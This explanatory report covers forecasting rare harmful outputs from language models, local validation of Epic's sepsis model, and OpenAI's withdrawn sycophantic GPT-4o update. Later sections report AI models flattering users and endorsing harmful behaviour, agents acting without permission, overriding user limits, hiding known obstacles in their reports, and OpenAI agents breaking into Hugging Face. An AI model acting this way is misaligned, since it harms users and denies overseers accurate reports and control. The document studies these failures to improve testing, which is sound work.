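A test that takes one answer from each of 1,000 queries may find nothing, even though some of the queries had a 1 percent chance of producing a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues look at the ten riskiest queries and extrapolate from them. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

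ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and rely on a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and other rare extremes. Under fairly general conditions, the score of the riskiest query rises by about the same amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Equivalently, −ln p shrinks by the same proportion each time.

Suppose that the tenth-riskiest of 1,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 0.1 percent, and the riskiest has 1 percent. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61, between the one-in-a-hundred query and the one-in-a-thousand query. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, it reaches 3.07 for the riskiest of 10,000 (a probability of about 5 percent) and 2.05 for the riskiest of 100,000 (about 13 percent). Jones and colleagues fit a line through all ten scores instead of using two points.

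Small risks also add up across queries. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 percent.

In the main experiment, a language model wrote queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, for two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time. The average error was about fiftyfold, so some of the other errors must have been very large. The method underestimated the probability in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

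It did better on multiple-choice questions about whether the model would seek power or resist a shutdown, where the average error was about 15 percent. The researchers caution that a model's choices on such questions may not match what it does when it can act freely.

The forecasts assume that test queries and real queries come from the same source, and the experiments were set up so that they did. But real attackers change their queries when one fails. A line fitted to only ten data points could also look quite different with another sample of test queries. The largest extrapolation in the experiments covered a thousandfold increase in queries. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but they haven't tested that.

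In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make similar forecasts but estimate each query's risk more efficiently. They used 309 queries in 25 wordings each, and forecast the risk for 70 percent of them from the other 30 percent. If wordings of the same query ended up in both groups, this was easier than forecasting the risk of new customers' queries.

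### Using replay on a company's own logs

An administrator can try replay without building a model if the company has recent conversations and customers' permission to use them. The best version to start with is the one already in service. If the replay doesn't reproduce that version's known failure rates, the company has to fix the replay before trusting a forecast for the next version. The company can then replay the same conversations with the old and new versions and compare the results.

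The rarer a failure is, the more replies the company must replay to estimate its rate. About 15 failures are enough to estimate a rate to within roughly 50 percent. Finding that many takes about 150,000 replayed replies if the failure occurs 10 times per 100,000, but only about 7,500 if it occurs 200 times per 100,000. A smaller company can therefore forecast only its common failures.

The company can make better use of a limited budget by replaying more of the conversations where failures are likely or serious. If 2 percent of requests concern bereavement, it could sample them ten times as often as the others and give each a tenth of the weight when calculating the overall rate. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for rare harms but have not tested it. Staff should also check a random sample of the replies the grader passed.

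Before release, the administrator should write down the predicted failure rates, the failure rate at which the company would hold or withdraw the new version, and the no-change forecast. If replay isn't more accurate than the no-change forecast over several releases, the company can still use it to look for new failures, but shouldn't base decisions on the predicted rates.

The Anthropic method suits a short list of severe failures, such as an assistant revealing another customer's address. The company could send the model each risky request hundreds of times and measure how quickly the highest elicitation probability grows. Because the published tests had large errors, the result can be a reason to add a safeguard or test further, but it can't show that a harm is rare enough to accept.

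Both methods rely on queries already collected or written. When an assistant improves, customers may start to trust it with legal or medical questions that they never asked the old version. People may also try new ways to trick it. A harm that builds up over weeks of conversation doesn't appear in any single reply, and the company has no forecast for a failure that nobody has thought to grade, unless the audit finds it. The gap is clearest when the assistant gets a new tool. If the company lets it cancel orders for the first time, the logs contain no conversations in which it could have cancelled the wrong one. The company would have to write tests for this itself and begin with a pilot in which staff approve each cancellation.

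## The Epic sepsis model and the need for local testing

OpenAI can check its forecasts because it runs both the replay and the live service, but a hospital that buys a warning model usually starts with only the supplier's figures. Hundreds of American hospitals had only the supplier's figures when they adopted a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

Sepsis contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs are vague. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose records software serves more than half of US hospitals, released a model that calculates a sepsis score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 or 20 minutes. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital sets.

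Epic developed and tested the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. The model came with software that hospitals already ran, so they could switch it on without collecting any evidence of their own. Outsiders had little information about the model. HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021) quotes researchers who complained that suppliers describe such models in confidential documents that are not peer reviewed.

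### The test at Michigan Medicine

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 admissions of 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 admissions, or about 7 percent.

Their main measure was the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of sepsis cases caught against the share of other patients falsely flagged, at every possible threshold. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, and the discrimination metric for agents compares random pairs in the same way. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

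An AUC doesn't tell a nurse how often to believe an alert. That also depends on the threshold and on how common sepsis is. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 admissions, or 18 percent. Wong, Otles and colleagues report that it missed 1,709 sepsis cases, so it caught 843, a sensitivity of 33 percent. The share of alerts that were right follows from these figures:

sensitivity × prevalence / alert rate = 0.33 × 0.066 / 0.181 ≈ 0.12.

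Only about one alert in eight (12 percent) was correct. The chance of sepsis was 6.6 percent across all patients and 5.4 percent for those the model did not flag, so the lack of an alert was hardly reassuring. Clinicians had also given timely antibiotics to most of the sepsis patients the model flagged. It flagged 183 who had not received them in time, or one for every 38 alerts.

### Why the supplier's figures were higher

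Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis used a different definition of sepsis but wasn't wrong. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic relied on billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. Epic also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of federal agencies.

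The choice of sepsis definition can change a model's measured performance considerably, even when the patients stay the same. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a later version of Epic's model on 198,494 hospital visits, using three common definitions. The AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85 depending on the definition, and the share of visits with sepsis ranged from 1.2 to 2.9 percent.

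Timing matters even more. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) analysed the original model's scores for 77,582 admissions at Michigan. It identified the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which suggests that a clinician already suspects sepsis. In 85 percent of sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria.

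| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians acted | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9 percent of these admissions, so when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians acted, an alert did no better than picking patients at random. The 0.87 was calculated correctly, but it includes alerts that arrived too late to help.

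The model used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs, so its score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment. Researchers call this label leakage. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that Jenna Wiens, one of the study's authors, suspects other inputs also reflect clinicians' suspicions. Leakage probably explains only part of the drop, because there is also less data early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47.

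Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the model performed worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. The researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers two Houston emergency departments, where the same threshold of 6 produced alerts on only 5 percent of visits. Over a six-hour window, the model caught 14.7 percent of sepsis cases, and 7.6 percent of its alerts were correct. The median warning time was zero minutes. The researchers note that their patients, mostly Hispanic or Black, probably differed from those whose data Epic had used, but they did not test whether this explained the result.

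### Epic's reply and its second version

Epic objected in 2021 that the Michigan researchers had chosen a low threshold in a "hypothetical configuration" (Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts but caught fewer cases, and the AUC of 0.63 doesn't depend on the threshold. Michigan's operations committee had also chosen a threshold of 6 for its alerts, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8.

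Epic also said customers could see the model's formula, inputs and accuracy figures, according to Fierce Healthcare. This openness is useful, especially for spotting inputs such as antibiotic orders, but hospitals can't tell from a formula how well the model will work on their own patients.

Epic released a second version of the model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of using one fixed formula, and Epic trained it to predict sepsis as defined by clinical criteria. Each hospital can also train it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems that had all trained it locally. For each system, the researchers found the threshold at which the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases.

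| Health system | AUC | Threshold needed | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 4.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 6.4% |
| Emory, Georgia | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 3.5% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 1.8% |

The old version ran in the background on the same patients and did worse everywhere. Its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and 7 to 14 percent of its alerts were correct. This comparison is fairer than comparing the new results with the AUC of 0.63 from 2021, because the 2026 study used a different definition and included emergency visits. The new version also performed better than the old one before clinicians acted, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90.

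Epic's own AUCs for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to those from outside evaluations. But a hospital couldn't have used them to set its alert threshold, and thresholds ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals. The hospital with the highest AUC also won't necessarily have the most trustworthy alerts. The model ranked patients better at MetroHealth than at Oregon, but a smaller share of the patients it flagged at MetroHealth had sepsis, because sepsis was much rarer there.

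The 60 percent figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour of a visit until a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower Michigan's sensitivity from 60 to about 42 percent.

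Dutta and colleagues tested the new version at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, without showing anyone the scores. Under the sepsis definition used in training, the AUC was 0.89. But 68 percent of the visits were by emergency patients who went home, and few of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, where a warning would be more useful, the AUC was 0.75. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases and false alarms, the model caught 82 percent of cases and flagged 21 percent of all visits. Eleven percent of the flagged patients had sepsis.

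The researchers say accuracy did not fall significantly when they counted only scores from before treatment, which is true for orders of antibiotics and blood cultures. But the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate test, so the model may still depend partly on what clinicians have already noticed.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) raises a further problem with the usual AUC, which uses only each patient's highest score during the stay. This preprint reports an AUC of 0.86 by that method, but 0.62 when every score is counted separately. The lower figure is closer to what a nurse needs to know when seeing a score at a particular moment.

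None of these studies shows that the second version saves lives. Dutta and colleagues cite one before-and-after study that found 44 percent lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital after the introduction of an alert based on Epic's model. They caution that the study identified patients from billing codes, and that staff paying more attention to sepsis may have diagnosed milder cases. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

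### What happened when COVID-19 arrived

A model that passes a local test can still become less useful when the patients change. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts from the first version of the Epic sepsis model three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9 to 21 percent. The number of patients fell 35 percent, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose 43 percent, from 953 to 1,363.

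Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share to only about 14 percent (953/6,634). The rest of the increase came from additional alerts.

The researchers did not measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been as accurate as earlier ones. But the extra alerts still created work when nurses had little time. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said they were getting too many.

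Hospitals can track the alert rate every day without waiting for diagnoses. In a hospital with 400 patients, a 9 percent rate means about 36 alerts a day, and chance alone would seldom push the number above 50. A 21 percent rate would mean 84. Across the 24 hospitals, the rate had already reached 15 percent two weeks after the first case. A change in the rate can't show whether the model has become less accurate, but it is a good reason to check. Someone needs the authority to switch the alerts off during that check.

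### How many patients a local test needs

Suppose a hospital expects the model to catch about 80 percent of sepsis cases and wants to estimate the true figure to within 5 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. The number of sepsis cases it needs is

n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246.

If 7 percent of admissions involve sepsis, 246 cases require about 3,500 admissions. Michigan had about 120 admissions a day in the 2021 study, so it could collect 246 cases in a month. Small hospitals need much longer, especially if sepsis is rare among their patients.

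| Sepsis rate | Admissions needed | Time at 120 a day | Time at 10 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 3,500 | 1 month | 1 year |
| 3% | 8,200 | 10 weeks | 2¼ years |
| 2% | 12,300 | 3½ months | 3⅓ years |

A small hospital can discover a serious failure much sooner. A model that catches 80 percent of sepsis cases has only about a 1 percent chance of catching 11 or fewer out of 20, while one that catches 33 percent, as at Michigan, has about a 99 percent chance. At a 7 percent sepsis rate, 20 cases take about 290 admissions, or a month at 10 a day.

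Checking for bias takes more patients. If a tenth of the 246 cases come from one ethnic group, the estimate for that group is accurate only to within about 16 percentage points. The hospital would need ten times as many admissions to make that estimate as precise as the overall one.

A shadow run can supply these cases if the software stores each score with a timestamp. Staff later determine which patients had sepsis and when it began. They can then count the cases the model would have caught before clinicians acted, and the alerts nurses would have had to answer. The hospital should decide how to define sepsis, what threshold to use and how many alerts its staff can handle before it looks at the results.

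Silent testing matters because a live alert can change the outcome it is supposed to predict. Common definitions count a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, a false alarm may be recorded as a correct prediction. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their study, where the alerts were live. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts.

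If clinicians miss a case of sepsis entirely and never treat it, the patient will count as not having sepsis under the same definitions, even in a shadow run. An alert for that patient would then count as a false alarm, although it was the kind the hospital most wanted. Doctors can look for such cases by reviewing a random sample of records, including some from patients without alerts. The sample has to be reasonably large. Dutta and colleagues checked their data against 35 patient records, and even if all 35 were correct, up to 8 percent of the rest could still be wrong.

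### Which hospitals test their models

Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 American Hospital Association survey in *Health Affairs*. About 65 percent of US hospitals, or 1,696, used predictive models connected to their patient records, according to MedTech Dive. Of these, 61 percent had tested the models' accuracy on their own data, and 44 percent had tested for bias, Healthcare Dive reports. Around 660 hospitals were therefore using models they had not tested for accuracy locally.

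Hospitals were more likely to test their models if they had developed them themselves, had high profit margins or belonged to a larger health system. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* adds that hospitals using a model from their health records supplier tested less often. Yet testing would be most useful to those hospitals, because the supplier developed the model on other hospitals' patients.

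Nong and colleagues suggest that hospitals skip tests because of cost, a lack of technical staff or financial incentives, underestimation of the possible harm, and a belief that nobody requires testing (Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*). Sample size is another obstacle for small hospitals. The nine-hospital study suggested that sepsis models may be most useful where patients are less sick and sepsis is rarer, but those hospitals also need the most admissions for a precise test.

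More recently, the US health department's technology policy office, ASTP (2025), found that 71 percent of hospitals were using predictive AI by 2024. Most of them evaluated models for accuracy and bias and monitored them after introduction, but fewer did so for all or most of their models. Three-quarters said that several groups shared responsibility for evaluation. These surveys rely on self-reports and don't measure the quality of the tests, so a hospital that checked one model on 20 patients could still report that it had tested for accuracy.

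### What to ask a supplier

The sepsis studies suggest several questions that a buyer should ask before switching a model on:

- How did the supplier define the event that the model predicts, and when did it count the event as having begun?
- How accurate is the model if only predictions from before staff acted count, and which inputs record something that staff have already done?
- What were the results at each test site, how common was the event there, and which patients did the supplier leave out?
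- At the suggested threshold, how many alerts will staff receive each day, and how many will be right?
- Can the buyer run the model silently, keep the scores with their times and publish the results?
- Will the supplier give notice before it changes the model, and can the buyer switch the alerts off immediately?

A supplier can answer most of these questions from its existing records, and a federal rule has required makers of certified health software to provide some of this information. The buyer should also ask for the underlying counts so that it can recalculate the share of correct alerts for its own patients. Suppose a model catches 60 percent of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 12 percent of patients without sepsis. About 25 percent of its alerts will be correct at a hospital where 6.4 percent of patients have sepsis, but only about 8 percent will be correct where 1.8 percent have it.

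Similarly, a company that rents a language model to detect fraudulent refund claims, for example, should check whether the model flags them before staff have marked the account as suspicious. It can test this with a shadow run on its own traffic if the contract allows one before the company has to commit.

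## The ChatGPT update that passed its tests and was withdrawn

In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that had done well in its tests, then withdrew it within days because of a fault that none of those tests measured. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear, even when that was false or harmful.

OpenAI published two accounts of the episode. The first and shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term user feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), described how the company trained and tested the update and why it went ahead with the release. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) called the first account "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good outage postmortem, the report engineers write after a service fails.

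### Five days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update, a new version of its GPT-4o model, on Thursday 24 April and finished by the end of Friday. It expected users to notice little difference, so it didn't announce the update in advance. Staff watched early use for two days and by Sunday were sure something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the model's flattery. On Monday they began returning all traffic to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

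About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. According to OpenAI, besides complimenting users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also describes it endorsing harmful statements. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a Bloomberg example in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them.

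### How the model learned to flatter

OpenAI first trains a ChatGPT model on examples of good responses. It then has the model write its own responses and scores them on several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and popular with users. Training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely, so the model's behavior depends on how much weight each signal gets.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also gave the model fresher data and changed how it used its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

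An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20 percent of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. At 40 percent, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. So if two changes each add 20 percentage points to the weight of user ratings, starting from zero, either change alone would still favor the honest reply, but both together would favor the flattering one.

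OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no results from removing the update's changes one at a time. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some conversations but had no evidence of a broad effect. The company evaluates the combined model before launch, so the fault was not missed for lack of testing the changes together.

### What OpenAI knew before launch

OpenAI had four kinds of evidence about the update.

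| Evidence | What it covered | Result | What it could reveal about sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good | Little, because no release test tracked it |
| Expert testers | Conversations with the model, judged partly by feel | Some said it felt slightly off | A change in tone and style, but not its cause |
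| Safety evaluations | Mostly malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Presumably passed, since the A/B test comes after these checks | Little about ordinary users seeking approval |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs up or down, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it | Potentially misleading, because people may prefer flattery |

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then used the same kind of rating to help decide whether the training had worked. A good result showed that the model had learned to win approval, but it could have done so through flattery.

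OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers there were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. But OpenAI had not turned any of this into a required pre-release test.

OpenAI had to choose between good test results and some testers' unease. It launched the update because the users who had tried it responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

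### Choosing what a staged release measures

Microsoft faced a similar problem with Azure Copilot, an assistant for its cloud service. Burns (2025) explained in *Safe Evaluation and Rollout of AI Models*, a conference talk given a month before the ChatGPT update, that a new model or prompt is rarely clearly "working" or "broken", because it makes some answers better and others worse. Microsoft's engineers therefore measure performance across many users before they decide whether a change has made the service worse and whether to fix it or roll it back.

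Burns treats a new prompt as a release that needs the same care as a new model. By that standard, OpenAI's prompt change on Sunday night was a second release. The emergency justified it, but changing a prompt can also cause new faults, and returning to the old model was the safer permanent solution.

An average across many users can hide a failure that affects one group, as with the customer-service assistant that got every question in Welsh wrong. An administrator therefore needs one main measure of improvement, such as the share of requests resolved, and separate limits on failures that would be unacceptable even if the average improved. Engineers call these limits guardrail metrics.

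Too many guardrails cause false alarms. With 20 independent metrics, each tested at the 5 percent level, a new version that is no worse than the old one has a 64 percent chance of appearing significantly different on at least one (1 − 0.95^20). Testing each at 0.25 percent keeps the overall chance below 5 percent but requires nearly twice as many users. So the administrator should reserve automatic limits for the failures that matter most and use other measures to decide what to investigate.

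### How many users a canary needs

Suppose the company's old assistant fails 1 percent of customers and the administrator wants to know if the new one fails 1.2 percent. On a million requests a day, the difference is 2,000 extra failures. The usual design accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally good and demands an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise if it is real. That 80 percent chance is called the test's power. With failure rates p₁ and p₂, the number of users needed in each group is

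n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

= 7.84 × 0.021756 / 0.000004 ≈ 43,000.

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. Because the difference between the rates is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of users. The table assumes that the canary gets 1 percent of the traffic and that each request comes from a different customer.

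| Rise in failure rate | Users in each group | Time at 10,000 a day | Extra failures a day after full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 | 6 hours | 10,000 |
| 1% to 1.5% | 7,700 | 18 hours | 5,000 |
| 1% to 1.2% | 43,000 | 4 days | 2,000 |
| 1% to 1.1% | 163,000 | 16 days | 1,000 |
| 0.1% to 0.12% | 431,000 | 43 days | 200 |

With only 5,000 users in each group, the test would detect a rise in the failure rate from 1 to 1.2 percent about 16 percent of the time. In the larger test, about 85 of the 43,000 canary users would experience a failure they would not have had with the old version, compared with 2,000 a day after a full release.

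These numbers apply if a reliable grader checks every answer. People spending a minute on each answer would need over 1,400 hours to check two groups of 43,000. An AI grader is faster, but if it wrongly flags 1 percent of good answers, the test needs about 82,000 users in each group. The company should also count customers rather than requests, because one customer's questions aren't independent.

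### When to stop and when to roll back

Staff will want to look at the results before the canary ends. If they check five times at equal intervals and stop as soon as the difference is significant at the 5 percent level, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14 percent. Using a 1 percent threshold for each check keeps the overall chance below 5 percent. Statisticians have more efficient rules, but all of them require the company to decide in advance how often it will look.

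These checks are meant to stop a bad version. Better early results are a poor reason to widen a release ahead of schedule, because new users may behave differently in their first few hours and some failures take days to appear.

Finding no significant difference isn't enough to justify widening the release either. If 1 percent of users in each group of 5,000 have a failure, the data are still compatible with the new version's failure rate being up to 0.4 percentage points higher, which would mean nearly 4,000 extra failures a day. With 43,000 users in each group, this upper limit falls to about 0.13 points. The administrator should widen the release only if the limit is below the largest increase the company has agreed to accept.

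Serious failures need a separate trigger, because waiting for a large sample would expose too many people. Suppose the old version gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 requests. If the new version is no worse, a canary handling 10,000 requests a day would give two or more such answers in a day about once every 200 days. Software could send all traffic back to the old version after the second such answer in a day, and staff could investigate afterwards. For something worse, such as revealing a customer's bank details, one confirmed case might be enough.

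A trigger is useful only if the company can act on it quickly. OpenAI took two days to recognise the problem, by which time everyone had the new version, and another day to complete the rollback. If it had kept the update at 1 percent of users over that weekend, the same delay would have affected far fewer people.

### When more users don't help

OpenAI had plenty of users to test on. One percent of ChatGPT's weekly users was about 5 million people, over ten times as many as the largest group in the table. OpenAI's two accounts of the update don't give the size of the A/B test, but no sample size would have solved the problem.

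If a harmful behaviour doesn't affect the metric, the two groups will have the same true score. The test will then raise an alarm only at its false-alarm rate, about 5 percent of the time, whether it includes 1,000 users or 100 million.

A larger test can even make matters worse if the harmful behavior raises the metric. Suppose users approve of 70 percent of balanced replies and 80 percent of flattering ones, and the new version raises the share of flattering replies from 5 to 25 percent. Its approval rate will rise from 70.5 to 72.5 percent. With 8,000 users in each group, the company has an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant increase in approval, and with 80,000 it is almost certain to find one.

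Widespread approval is also consistent with the complaints that followed the launch. Most people may have liked their own replies while a minority found theirs disturbing, and a thumbs-up count can rise despite that minority. After the release, people could also compare examples online. An A/B test records each user's reaction separately, and users who see only the new version may not realise that it praises everyone.

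OpenAI responded to the short-term bias by promising to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A company can measure long-term satisfaction by leaving a small group of users on the old version for several weeks after a release. This would help if users grow tired of flattery. It wouldn't help someone who stays satisfied for months with an assistant that keeps confirming a false belief, because satisfaction doesn't measure harm.

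Staff can look for unmeasured problems by reading conversations. If 2 percent of a canary's conversations contain a visible fault, a random sample of 200 has a 98 percent chance of including at least one. A subtle change in tone is harder to spot in a single conversation, so reviewers should also compare old and new replies to the same message without knowing which is which. The company can generate those pairs before launch by replaying traffic. Once the reviewers can describe what bothers them, the company can write a grader for it and measure how often it occurs.

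### Was the evidence missing or ignored?

OpenAI says that its offline tests were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy and that its A/B tests lacked the right signals. On this reading, management made a reasonable decision with incomplete evidence, and the remedy is to add tests.

But OpenAI also had a warning from people whose job was to notice what the tests missed. How much weight it deserved depends on how often testers have such doubts about good updates. Suppose that one update in ten has a serious behaviour problem, and that testers express unease about 80 percent of the bad ones and 20 percent of the good ones. After a warning, the chance of a serious problem rises from 10 to 31 percent:

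(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31.

Now suppose management believes a favourable A/B test is three times as likely for a good update as for a bad one. The chance that the update is bad falls back to 13 percent, and launching looks reasonable. But if users reward the problem, a favourable result is at least as likely for a bad update as for a good one, so the chance should have stayed at 31 percent or risen. In this example, management's mistake was how it combined the evidence, and a bigger A/B test would have reinforced that mistake.

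The testers' warning was less clear than it seems in hindsight, which weakens the case that OpenAI ignored it. They said only that something felt off and did not report sycophancy. If they had felt the same way about most earlier updates, the remark would have meant little. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, so it had at least some history to compare it with.

Even a vague warning could have justified a delay of a few days. OpenAI could have kept the trial small while it asked the testers for examples and measured the behaviour they disliked, although it presents the choice as one between launching and withholding the update. Adding a sycophancy test alone might not have prevented the launch. At the time, OpenAI used its evaluations of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress rather than to block launches, and it might have treated a poor sycophancy score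 the same way.

The missing test made the warning easy to dismiss, but the bigger failure seems to have been that OpenAI had no rule requiring anyone to resolve the warning before launch.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

After the rollback, OpenAI promised that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and explain the known limitations of even small updates. It also planned opt-in trials "in some cases", so a later launch without a trial would not clearly break that promise.

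The best evidence that OpenAI changed its practice is that in September 2026 it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to carry out complex tasks with little supervision. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). In tests, the model sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when that was unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

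Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become better at complex tasks and less prone to "laziness", or giving up before a task was finished. Jain described a trade-off, because an agent that persists despite obstacles may also override limits its user has set. A company that measured only completed tasks would have seen an improvement. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey by Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), recommends that release decisions also use measures of how an agent did the work, such as how often it broke a constraint.

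This time, OpenAI blocked a launch because of behaviour problems despite gains elsewhere, as it had promised. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* says that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. The decision shows that OpenAI will act on bad test results, but not what it would do if the tests looked good and only its experts were worried, as happened in 2025.

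Outside pressure may also have influenced the decision. In the preceding months, OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI had just paused some work on its most capable models. OpenAI still gave up a major release, but it is hard to know whether it would have done so without that pressure.

### The releases that followed

OpenAI withheld part of the GPT-6.1 family but released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model, in October. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) says that Terra was more likely than the older GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope and to be honest about what had blocked its work. This comparison doesn't show how often Terra still fails.

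OpenAI unveiled GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after the cancellation (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). By then it had added more formal checks. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now uses safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release.

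OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes an evaluation of honesty about obstacles, called "Blocker Deception". According to the card's summary, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported their work. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how that model reported its work, but released GPT-6.2 Astra despite a decline in that area.

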